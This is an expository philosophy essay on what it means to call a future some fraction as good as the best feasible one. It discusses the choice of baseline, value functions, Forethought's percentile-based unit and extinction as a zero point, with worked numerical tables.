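# Defining the best achievable future as a baseline for measuring lost value

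## What it means to say a future reaches a fraction of the best

Writers on the long-term future sometimes say, for example, that a future would be 10% as good as it could have been. This is a claim in axiology, the branch of ethics that deals with which outcomes are better than others. It describes a value shortfall, the gap between the worth of a future and the worth of the best feasible future. A future that reaches 10% of the best has a shortfall of 90%.

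Anyone who says that a future reaches 10% of the best has made several choices, often without stating them. They have set a baseline by picking a best feasible future to count as one and another outcome to count as zero, since a percentage needs a zero point. They have also assumed a moral view on which the difference in value between two outcomes has a size, because a view that only ranks futures from worst to best can't produce a percentage.

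The fraction matters because people calculate with it. *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a series from the research organisation Forethought, starts from an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and a future that, given survival, is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10% of the best, an expected gain of 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add the missing 90% with 80% probability, an expected gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the 10% to just 12.5% would add as much expected value as removing every threat to survival. Whether these calculations are meaningful depends on what kind of number the 10% is.

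### From a ranking to numbers

The numbers come from a betterness ordering, which ranks prospects by how good they are impartially rather than by how much a particular person wants them. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. For example, a 30% chance of a flourishing civilisation with a 70% chance of extinction is one prospect, and a guaranteed flourishing civilisation is another.

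In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of prospects can be represented by numbers if it meets four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Their theorem concerned a person's preferences, but Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* applies it to impartial betterness. Each of the four conditions has critics.

Completeness means that of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a doubtful case, in which either two more people in the world learn to read or two more people live to sixty. Perhaps neither prospect is better, and perhaps they are not exactly equal either. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection of essays on such cases, the philosopher Ruth Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Things are incommensurable if no common unit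 measures them, and incomparable if nothing positive can be said about how they compare. Incommensurable things can still be comparable, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. So the lack of a natural unit of goodness is no objection to completeness. But Chang also holds that two comparable things can be "on a par", a fourth relation in which neither is better and they are not equal. If some futures are on a par, completeness fails even though nothing is incomparable.

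Chang also argues that every comparison is a comparison in some respect. Philosophy may be better than pushpin (a children's game) for gaining understanding but worse for training hand and eye. Whole futures have to be compared in something like overall goodness, so a person who doubts that futures have any such property will reject the comparison. Forethought acknowledges that some reasonable views do reject it, and calls completeness "a very substantive assumption".

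Transitivity is the condition that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. It can seem to fail when different features stand out in different comparisons. Someone choosing among three cars might prefer the second to the first for its speed, the third to the second for its safety, and the first to the third for its looks. One standard defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, in which a person with circular preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up with what they started with, minus the money. This argument depends on trading, and nobody can trade whole futures. The philosopher John Broome's defence, that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, applies better to futures.

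Continuity holds for a bad, a middling and a good prospect if some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as good as the middling one. People cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reply to the common objection that nobody would risk their life for $10. Continuity is a more demanding condition when the prospects are futures. Suppose someone holds that no gain in the quality of a surviving future could make up for any added chance of extinction. Then no gamble between extinction and the best future is exactly as good as a merely decent future. Any chance of extinction makes the gamble worse than the decent future, and removing that chance leaves the best future, which is better than the decent one. A person with this view can still rank futures but cannot say what fraction of the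 best the decent one reaches.

Independence is the condition that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with any third prospect is at least as good as A mixed with that prospect in the same proportion. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample. In one version, there are a hundred numbered tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the risky option pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people choose the safe option. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the risky one, although both options changed in the same way. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake. If these people are not mistaken, then someone who gives the same special weight to a guaranteed good future may rank futures in a way that no value function can represent.

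When a ranking meets all four conditions, there is a value function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the better of two prospects always has the higher expected value (the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability). An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to construct one. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on the scale, we offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until it is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can choose any numbers for Amsterdam and Cardiff as long as Cardiff's is higher, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if they are 0 and 1, but 4 if they are 1 and 5.

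Both sets of numbers represent the traveller's ranking equally well, because multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that the ranking determines everything about it except the zero and the unit.

A ranking of sure outcomes alone would fix only the order of the numbers assigned to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as an example of a merely ordinal scale. It runs from 1 to 10, but equal steps on it do not represent equal differences in hardness. Averages of such numbers are not meaningful, because renumbering the outcomes can change which average is higher even when the ranking stays the same. For example, an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and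 4 has an average of 3, while an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. If the 5 is renumbered as 10, the order of the outcomes is unchanged, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and is now the higher of the two.

### Why "10% as good" needs a zero

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) drew the relevant distinction between interval and ratio scales. On an interval scale, ratios of differences are meaningful, but the zero is conventional. A ratio scale has a non-arbitrary zero, so it also makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

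Temperature can be measured on both kinds of scale. According to *SI Units*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, 10 °C is 50 °F or about 283 kelvins, and 20 °C is 68 °F or about 293 kelvins. Going from the first temperature to the second doubles the number in Celsius, raises it by 36% in Fahrenheit, and raises it by less than 4% in kelvins. Only the kelvin figure is a fact about heat, because only the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. But the step from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C on all three scales (in Fahrenheit, 36 degrees against 18). Stevens makes the same point with time. Calendar dates form an interval scale, so the year 2000 was not twice the year 1000, while lengths of time form a ratio scale, so twenty minutes is twice ten minutes.

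A von Neumann-Morgenstern value function has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale. Until someone specifies a non-arbitrary zero, calling a future "10% as good as the best" is as meaningless as saying that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C. Value may have an absolute zero, as temperature does, but the four conditions do not establish where it is, so identifying it would take a moral argument.

The repair is to measure both futures from a named outcome:

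**fraction = (value of the future − value of the zero) / (value of the best − value of the zero)**

The subtraction removes any constant added to all the values, and the division removes any multiplier. Two people whose numbers differ only in these ways will therefore get the same fraction, provided they agree on which outcome is the zero and which is the best. With the traveller's second set of numbers, Bangkok scores (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), which is 0.75 again.

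People who disagree about where zero lies on the value scale can get very different fractions. Suppose a future is worth 60 on some value function, and the best feasible future is worth 100.

| Outcome chosen as zero | Its value | Calculation | Fraction of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome worth nothing on this function | 0 | 60 / 100 | 0.6 |
| A worst future | −100 | 160 / 200 | 0.8 |
| The present world | 50 | 10 / 50 | 0.2 |

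The future and the moral view are the same in every row, but the shortfall depends on the baseline. It is 20% measured from the worst future and 80% measured from the present world, so someone could make the future look better by choosing the first. The fraction also doesn't have to lie between zero and one. If the present world had been worth 70, the same future would have scored about −0.33 measured from the present, because it would have been worse than the present.

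Some conclusions don't depend on where zero is set, and Forethought's factor of 36 is one of them. Its 10% figure sets extinction at zero. Suppose zero were instead a terrible future, as far below extinction as the best future is above it. Extinction would then score 0.5 and the 10% future 0.55, which sounds far less alarming. But securing survival would gain 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and perfecting the surviving futures would gain 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. The ratio is still 36 because it compares two differences in value.

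### The gamble behind the number

Forethought defines a future's score using the same method used to place Bangkok. A future scores *p* if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and the zero outcome otherwise. A future that scores 0.6 is therefore as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of the zero outcome.

The rows of the table are then consistent with one another. Measured from the outcome worth 0, the future is as good as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of that outcome. Measured from the worst future, it is as good as an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60). Measured from the present world, it is as good as a 20% chance of the best and an 80% chance of things staying as they are, which also comes to 60. A speaker who gives the fraction without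 saying which outcome counts as zero has not specified the other outcome in the gamble.

This makes the opening claim a strong one. If extinction has zero value, calling a future 10% as good as the best means that an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. Many people who would accept the 10% figure would reject the gamble. Forethought concedes that such judgments are not intuitively obvious, even about futures that look wonderful in absolute terms.

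One objection is that the gamble measures caution as well as value. Someone could feel that a future is worth only 30% as much as the best one and still think it better than a 60% chance of the best with extinction otherwise, because so much would be at risk. The definition does not allow this, because a guaranteed future that is better than the 60% gamble scores above 0.6, so the 30% must describe some other quantity. This is a drawback, though the definition at least gives people who disagree a question they can ask each other. Economists have also constructed interval scales without lotteries, so the gamble is not the only possible way to assign a number.

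### Better, and right to choose

A gamble can be better than a sure thing and still be wrong to take. Forethought says a person might hope for the gamble, because they think it is the more valuable prospect, and also believe that nobody may impose risks of that size on other people. A value function ranks prospects but does not determine which acts are permissible, so a person who thinks that promises, rights or special duties to people now alive limit the pursuit of good outcomes can use the fraction without contradiction. Using it does not require accepting consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its outcomes.

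A more radical opponent might deny that any outcome is better or worse than another. Forethought suspects that any plausible view of this sort will need some stand-in for goodness, if only to make sense of the claim that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. That seems right, but a stand-in that supports that comparison need not rank every pair of futures, let alone every pair of gambles, and defining the fraction requires both rankings.

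### What "attainable" could mean

The top of the scale is as open to dispute as the bottom. If the bottom is set at 0, a future worth 60 reaches 0.6 of the best when the best is worth 100, but only 0.1 when the best is worth 600. The value of the best feasible future depends on the feasible set, which is the set of outcomes that count as attainable under stated constraints. People who say a future was "as good as it could have been" rarely state those constraints.

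The best achievable future may mean the best that is physically possible, given the laws of nature and the matter and energy within reach. It may mean the best that people could bring about through institutions that could realistically exist and last. Or it may mean a moral ideal, the world as it would be if everyone acted as they should, whether or not it can be reached from here. Forethought instead uses the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so its ceiling also depends on a judgement of probability.

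## Forethought's scale and the one-in-ten-thousand future

That percentile comes from *No Easy Eutopia*, which Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought published in August 2025. MacAskill (2025) collects it with the rest of the series in *Better Futures*. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-ideal future to an uninhabited island that a ship's crew hopes to reach. Even with poor navigation, the crew could easily find a large island close to port, but not a small, distant one. The island's size depends on which futures count as near-ideal, and four definitions set that boundary.

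A best feasible future is any future at least as good as the 99.99th-percentile outcome on a well-informed probability distribution over all futures. Together, these futures have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of occurring. On Forethought's scale, a best feasible future is worth 1, and extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity is worth 0, though setting zero there creates problems. A near-best future, or "eutopia", is worth more than 0.9, and a mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5.

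The last two thresholds are only labels. Forethought points out that going from 0.10 to 0.20 adds the same value as going from 0.45 to 0.55, although only the second step makes a future mostly-great.

Read literally, the definition of the top of the scale gives a value of 1 to every future at or above the 99.99th percentile. Some of those futures may be far better than others, and a value function must give a better future a higher number. The definition works if the future exactly at the 99.99th percentile is worth 1 and anything better scores above 1. The scale then has no fixed maximum. The best future could score 1.01 or in the thousands, depending on how much better it is than the one at the 99.99th percentile.

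### Why a percentile, and whose probabilities

Moorhouse and MacAskill want the best feasible future to be one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. They chose the word "eutopia" over "utopia" because a eutopia need not be perfect, unique or unattainable. A maximum would fit this aim badly because it would depend on the single best outcome with any chance of happening. Anyone who thought of a better but extremely unlikely outcome would have to lower the score of every other future. On moral views that set no upper limit to value, there may not be a maximum. A percentile avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how good the futures above it are.

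Calculating a percentile requires a probability distribution, and it isn't obvious whose to use. One option is the objectively correct distribution, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't want to assume that a unique one exists. Even if one does, it might be useless. If the present fully determines the future, this distribution would give the actual future a probability of one, so the actual future would count as the best feasible future, however bad it was.

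Another option is the reader's own distribution at the time of reading. The value of the best feasible future would then depend on what the reader believed at that time, so a reader who later learned that much better futures were possible would have no reason to revise that value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill choose a middle option, which they call a "pseudo-objective" distribution. It consists of the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign if they were much better informed than we are but still couldn't predict chaotic processes, in which tiny differences decide the result. This observer might know how much energy civilisation could ever collect, but not who will win a close election in fifty years.

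This lets people be wrong about the best feasible future and correct themselves. But "much better informed" is vague, and the vagueness affects the unit. The more the observer knows, the fewer futures the observer considers possible, and the closer the 99.99th percentile comes to the value of what will actually happen. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, takes the subjective option and sets the unit at the 99.99th percentile of "your probability distribution over value" rather than an imagined observer's. Under that wording, two people who agree about how good a future is can still give it different scores if one is more hopeful about what else might have happened.

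### Five factors multiplied together

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the island is small because a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. For example, a civilisation might fill the universe with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. That future lacks almost everything of value if those things matter as well as pleasure, but if only pleasure matters, a civilisation of friends, scholars and artists may waste most of its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill give similar examples about population size, inequality and the rights of digital beings, and in most of them no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

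Forethought models the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. For example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

In their toy model the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages a half, so the mean value of a future with five factors is 1/2 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.031. The chance that a future is worth more than some value *x* is

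**1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x**

Setting this chance to one in a thousand gives the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, and setting it to one in ten thousand gives the 99.99th, about 0.64. The essay's toy model uses the 99.9th percentile as its best feasible future, although the essay's definition implies the 99.99th. The table compares the two and adds the model's ceiling of 1, which a future can approach but never reach. The last column assumes an 80% chance of survival and divides the gain from raising every surviving future to the unit by the gain from making survival certain.

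| Future given the value one | Its value in the model | Mean value as a share of it | Chance of a mostly-great future | Perfecting futures ÷ securing survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.6% | 57 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 78 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 3.1% | 0.08% | 124 |

The mean value of a future is the same in every row, but its score in the last row is half its score in the first. The fourth column bears on whether a moral view counts as "fussy", Forethought's term for a view on which mostly-great futures are very unlikely. Forethought suggests a chance below 1% as the test. By that test, the five-factor view is fussy with the percentile used in the definition but not with the one used in the toy model.

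That test also uses a narrower set of futures than the unit does. It covers only futures in which humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. The unit is based on all futures, including those in which people try hard and succeed. If such success has more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it may well determine the unit, and the test then compares futures without such efforts to futures in which they succeed. So a low chance of a mostly-great future on the fussiness test doesn't mean the real chance is low. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, makes this point with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

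The number of factors can matter more than the choice between percentiles. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) summarised the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if value is a product of numerous factors, people who fix some of them will still get many others wrong, and the future will still be an extreme failure. He concluded that far more value is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right. MacAskill replied that the objection holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five.

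Using the 99.99th percentile as the baseline gives a strange result when there are a hundred factors. The mean value is 1/2 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The 99.99th percentile is only about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so the mean is about 10% of the baseline. That is twice the five-factor score, even though almost every future in the hundred-factor model is worthless compared with the ceiling.

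Another commenter, OscarD, raised the general problem by asking whether anything important happens in the top 0.01% of futures. On an extreme enough view, he said, most of the value would be there, and fixing the scale at the 99.99th percentile might not work as well. The toy model supports his concern, since the top 0.01% of futures contributes about 0.2% of expected value with five factors but about 99.9% with a hundred. MacAskill's reply addressed a graph that OscarD had drawn but did not answer the question. The question matters because a 10% score can mean either that the typical future is moderately worse than a very good one or that nearly all the value lies beyond the point where the scale reads 1.

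### How better prospects can lower the score

In a smaller example, the percentile falls on a different kind of future. Suppose surviving futures are worth 1, 10 or 1,000, and extinction is worth zero. The best kind has a probability of 0.00005, the middle kind 0.1, and nearly all the rest are worth 1. Half of the top ten-thousandth of futures are then worth 1,000 and half are worth 10, so the 99.99th-percentile future is worth 10. A future worth 10 therefore scores 1 and has no shortfall.

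Suppose the chance of the best kind rises to 0.0002, at the expense of futures worth 1. The top ten-thousandth now consists entirely of futures worth 1,000, so a future worth 10 scores 0.01. Its shortfall has risen from zero to 99%, although the future itself is the same. The expected value of the future has risen from about 1.95 to 2.10, but as a share of the best feasible future it has fallen from 19.5% to 0.21%, so someone who followed only the score would conclude that things had become much worse.

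MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipate this. In a footnote, they say that "best feasible future" must keep referring to the same future. Otherwise an action that improved every outcome would also raise the standard those outcomes are measured against, which they compare to a receding oasis. If the unit in the example stays at 10, the improvement raises the expected score from 0.195 to 0.210. If it stays at 1,000, the score rises from 0.00195 to 0.00210. Either way, the score correctly rises by just under 8%.

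The same thing can happen with a real proposal. In the exchange with Shulman, Moorhouse pointed out that making the factors more correlated can greatly improve the expected value of the future without raising the average of any single factor. If the five factors always moved together, the mean value of a future would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, or from 4.9% to 26% of the old unit of 0.64. But the 99.99th percentile would also rise, almost to 1, so an analyst who recalculated it would put the mean at only 17% of the new unit and miss part of the benefit.

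Fixing the unit solves the problem when an action changes the chances of different futures, but not when people discover that they were wrong about those chances. In the three-value example, the chance of the best kind of future might have been 0.0002 all along, and people might have only just found out. The pseudo-objective distribution is meant to allow for such discoveries, so the score of a future worth 10 ought to fall from 1 to 0.01. A fall in the score is a correction if our information changed, but an error if the world did. Often both change at once, because when a technology makes better futures possible, people also learn what is possible.

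### What the scale is used for

The 80% and 10% in the series' opening calculation stand for "above 80%" and "below 10%", which MacAskill describes as close to his own views. Forethought's supplement treats a range of figures as reasonable. At one end, survival has a 65% chance and surviving futures are worth 50%, which makes the problem of mediocre futures 1.9 times as large as the problem of extinction. At the other end, the figures are 99% and 1%, which makes it 9,801 times as large. The supplement leans towards a ratio of around 100.

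These ratios depend on the scale's unit but not on its zero point. Suppose the best feasible future were ten times better than MacAskill thinks, with everything else the same. His 10% would become 1%, and the factor of 36 would become 396, because the calculation measures how much humanity would gain by reaching the best feasible future. A new unit wouldn't affect a comparison between two particular projects. If one raises the chance of survival by a percentage point and the other makes surviving futures better by a fixed amount, the new unit rescales both gains equally.

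The low figure for surviving futures conflicts with most people's intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They ask whether it would be better to have this future for certain or to take a one-in-ten chance of the very best future, with humanity dying out within a few centuries otherwise. Their own intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

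A person could try to keep the intuition by adopting a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit, and setting the limit so low that common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to it. Forethought argues that many versions of this view are still fussy. Suppose the view adds up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, and treats the two alike. A civilisation that fills all 10²² reachable stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things contains one star system's worth of them. Common-sense utopia contains about one star system's worth of good things, so if that much good is at least halfway to the upper limit, that much bad is at least halfway to the lower one. The good in the other star systems can't make up for it because the total for good things has almost reached its limit. The civilisation therefore scores below 0.5 and isn't mostly great.

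A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit does avoid this result. But then, when good and bad are almost evenly matched on a huge scale, a tiny change in the balance can take a future from as bad as extinction to near-best. I find this a weaker objection than Forethought does, since

 so close a balance would be rare, but it does count against the view.

The supplement also uses the unit to define survival. Humanity fails to survive, by this definition, if something happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a future of near-zero value, meaning within 0.1 percentage points of zero. In the three-value example, a future worth 1 scores 10% when the unit is 10, well above that threshold, but 0.1% when the unit is 1,000, exactly at the threshold. One of Forethought's illustrations puts common-sense utopia at 0.0001, or 0.01%, on a moral view without an upper limit. On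 that view, events that permanently committed humanity to common-sense utopia would count as a failure to survive, as extinction would.

### The forum discussion of April 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long discussion of the series in April 2026. In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers to put questions to Moorhouse, who answered them in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*.

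A participant named James argued that people in the far future will probably be very different from us, because they will be able to modify themselves and their descendants. He thought we should therefore expect the future to be neutral in value. Moorhouse replied that one could coherently be more hopeful, for example by trusting future people to work out what is valuable. He also worried about a "missing mood" in Forethought's way of measuring, because saying that a future achieves a minute fraction of the best feasible value makes it sound barren and hollow. He called that impression a mistake, since common-sense utopia might score close to zero and still be wildly better than the world today, with real joy, freedom and discovery.

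Moorhouse is right about what the number means. A neutral future is no better than extinction, but a future that scores 0.0001 is better by an amount that could exceed all the good in history so far. The score measures that amount only relative to the best achievable future. Careless reading explains some of the misleading impression, but the supplement's definition of survival also contributes. It puts extinction and a wonderful future with a tiny score in the same category, and a reader who sees "near-zero value" there has little reason to imagine a hundred billion happy people.

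Another participant, Rafael, accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but objected to the island metaphor. He preferred to picture society as a ship already drifting through a sea with better and worse regions. For him, the priority is to improve the ship so that it moves reliably towards better regions, even if it never finds the best one. He noted that the series is itself pessimistic about reaching the island, and argued that if both approaches will probably miss it, the one that makes things better along the way looks more attractive.

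In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agreed that the island could mislead, since we can also ask how well things are going on board. He then distinguished two worries. The first is that people might pursue the best chance of a great future even when another course has higher expected value. Suppose one strategy offers a 2% chance of a future worth 0.6, with extinction otherwise, and another guarantees a future worth 0.05. Only the first could lead to a mostly-great future, but its expected value is 0.012, less than a quarter of the second's. Moorhouse found this worry plausible and gave the example of concentrating power in a few people and hoping they make the right decisions. He said aiming at great futures is only a rule of thumb for finding the course with the highest expected value.

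The second worry arises when the gamble has the higher expected value. If the 2% chance were 10%, the gamble would be worth 0.06, more than the guaranteed future, despite a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse was sympathetic to this worry too, and answered that the strategy with the highest expected value may not be the right one to choose.

He hoped that in practice the two approaches would lead to similar recommendations, since a concentration of power looks bad for both. Rafael replied with a case from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the nearest good arrangement of society lies in the opposite direction from the best one. Such a society has to choose between a modest improvement it can count on and a larger one it may never reach.

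## Extinction as the zero point

The bad outcome in all of those gambles was extinction, which Forethought gives the value zero. One reason for this choice is that it simplifies the calculation, since the expected value of the future is then the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of the futures in which humanity survives. Extinction also seems easier to picture than a worst possible future. But people use the word "extinction" for events that differ greatly in value, and on some moral views none of them belongs at the bottom of the scale.

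### Which extinction

Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) therefore treats only premature extinction as a catastrophe. Forethought's full essay specifies "near-term extinction", while its summary puts extinction a few hundred years away. Over three centuries, a population of ten billion would live a total of three trillion person-years. The value of those years is negligible next to that of a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, but it might not be if total value has a low upper limit.

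How extinction happens also affects its score. If everyone dying painlessly scores zero, then a war that kills everyone through years of famine scores less than zero.

Forethought's essay also requires that no morally valuable successor replaces humanity. Greaves explains that the loss of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into another species, or if intelligent and sentient machines took our place. Even machines without feelings might go on to create large numbers of happy beings. Who counts as a successor depends on why survival matters, and Mogensen (2023) contrasts two answers in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value will probably exclude descendants whose minds are very unlike ours, while someone who cares about which values govern the future can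 accept such descendants if they came to differ from us for good reasons.

The supplement to Forethought's series, by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, sets zero at the extinction of all Earth-originating life, a stricter condition than the essay's. They think it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation if only humans died out. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nothing from Earth did.

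Aliens affect the score because Forethought defines value as the difference that Earth-originating life makes to the universe. Suppose humanity could settle 100 galaxies, and aliens would take 50 of them if humanity were absent. If both are present, humanity and the aliens split those 50 evenly. A galaxy put to the best use is worth 1, and a galaxy put to typical use, by humanity or by aliens, is worth 0.1. The table also includes an AI takeover in which the AI spreads as humanity would but creates nothing of value.

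| Outcome | Settled from Earth | Settled by aliens | Total value | Score with extinction at zero | Score with AI takeover at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Worthless AI takeover | 75 | 25 | 2.5 | −3.4% | 0 |
| Typical human future | 75 | 25 | 10 | 6.9% | 10% |
| Best human future | 75 | 25 | 77.5 | 100% | 100% |

Without aliens, the typical future would score 10%. With them it scores 6.9%, because some of what humanity achieves would have happened anyway. Forethought's formula gives 7.7% for these figures, because it subtracts the value that aliens lose to humanity but still credits humanity with all 100 galaxies. The formula is right to lower the score, but it lowers it too little. If aliens would have taken all 100 galaxies, the typical human future would make no difference and score zero, but the formula would still give it about 5%.

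The AI takeover scores below zero because it keeps aliens out of 25 galaxies they would have used. Forethought's definition of survival excludes only futures of near-zero value, so humanity would have "survived" such a takeover. MacAskill and Trammell don't want that result, so for some comparisons they move the zero to the takeover. They say aliens still lower the score of human futures on this scale. In the example, aliens don't affect those scores, because they hold the same 25 galaxies in every outcome except extinction, and subtracting the takeover's value cancels their contribution.

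### Extinction as a difference

Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Because this is a difference between two outcomes, it is the same wherever the zero of the value function lies, so she doesn't have to say what extinction itself is worth. This value includes our effects on animals but leaves out anything that would happen without us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

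Suppose the expected value of the world is 50 on some value function, and would be 30 if humanity died out painlessly today. Humanity's future is then worth 20. If a permanent dictatorship would lower the expected value to 35, it would destroy 15 of the 20, or 75%. Greaves considers calling an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and suggests 50% or 90% as a reasonable threshold.

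Greaves measures value as a fraction of the future we can now expect, whereas Forethought measures it as a fraction of the best feasible future. If the best feasible future were worth 230, the world would score 10% on Forethought's scale before the dictatorship and 2.5% after it. Greaves's fraction measures how much of our prospects an event destroys, even if those prospects were already poor.

A definition based on what extinction would lose also needs an account of what would happen instead. Mogensen considers the objection that extinction at any particular date is never very bad, because whatever caused it would otherwise have killed everyone slightly later. Philosophers face the same problem with individual deaths. If a bus kills a young woman, we could compare her death to a life in which the bus only injures her and she dies a few weeks later, but then her death would hardly seem a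 loss. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Mogensen instead imagines what would happen if the cause were removed as completely as possible while earlier history stayed the same. This is easy with a bus or an asteroid but harder with climate change, because removing all the warming would also mean changing earlier history.

Greaves's definition works without a privileged zero, but only if extinction would be a large loss. Suppose painless extinction would raise the expected value from 50 to 60. Humanity's future is then worth −10 relative to extinction, and half of that is −5. An event counts as a catastrophe on the 50% threshold if the loss it causes is greater than −5, so an event that changes nothing would count, as would one that raises the expected value by 4. Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is enormously bad, and says that people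 who deny this will need a different benchmark.

### Views on which the anchor fails

Some of these people hold person-affecting views, on which the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people. In a simple version, painless extinction deprives people alive now of the rest of their lives, but nobody who would have been born later loses anything. The scale then measures only what is at stake for present people. A future in which they live long, happy lives could score close to 1 even if nobody came after them.

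A related view, the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse while adding a happy life makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to favour extinction, since any long future will include some miserable lives and the happy ones count for nothing. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. Compare three populations, with each number standing for one person's lifetime wellbeing:

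- 5
- 5, 1, 1
- 5, −1, 5

The first outcome is not better than the second, because the two extra lives are worth living. The third is plausibly better than the second, because one person gains 4 and another loses only 2. So the first can't be better than the third, even though the third adds a miserable life. But similar reasoning shows that added happy lives can cancel a benefit as well as a harm, so survival might not be better than extinction. In that case a future has no score, because there is no distance between it and the zero point to measure.

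On suffering-focused views, extinction may be better than most futures. Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how little suffering they contain, so no future can be better than one without any. If extinction ended all suffering, it would be as good as the best feasible future. Human extinction alone wouldn't do this, because animals would go on suffering, and whether they would suffer more or less without us is an empirical question.

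A more moderate view holds that no amount of wellbeing can make up for suffering beyond a certain depth. Mogensen (2022) derives it from two main premises and some structural principles in *The weight of suffering*, and his main objection to it is that it also seems to favour extinction. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply is to set the threshold at misery so extreme that perhaps no life will ever reach it. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that the view could be combined with other principles that count against extinction, and questions the assumption that extinction is bad, particularly if it came about because people chose not to have children. If the view extends to risks, so that no benefit can justify any chance of a life with suffering that deep, it also violates continuity, and futures have no scores.

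Even a total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of every being, might favour human extinction for the sake of animals. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people think those lives are not worth living. Humans also displace wild animals, and Mogensen cites an average decline of 28% in the numbers of land vertebrates over four decades. The return of wild animals after our extinction would raise the value of the zero point if their lives are worth living and lower it if they are not.

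### Collapsed and negative scales

The next table shows how these disagreements affect the score. It varies only the value of extinction, keeping the best feasible future at 100, a mediocre future at 60 and a bad one at 20.

| Value of extinction | Score of the mediocre future | Score of the bad future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 99 | −39 | −79 |
| 100 | undefined | undefined |
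| 110 | 5 | 9 |

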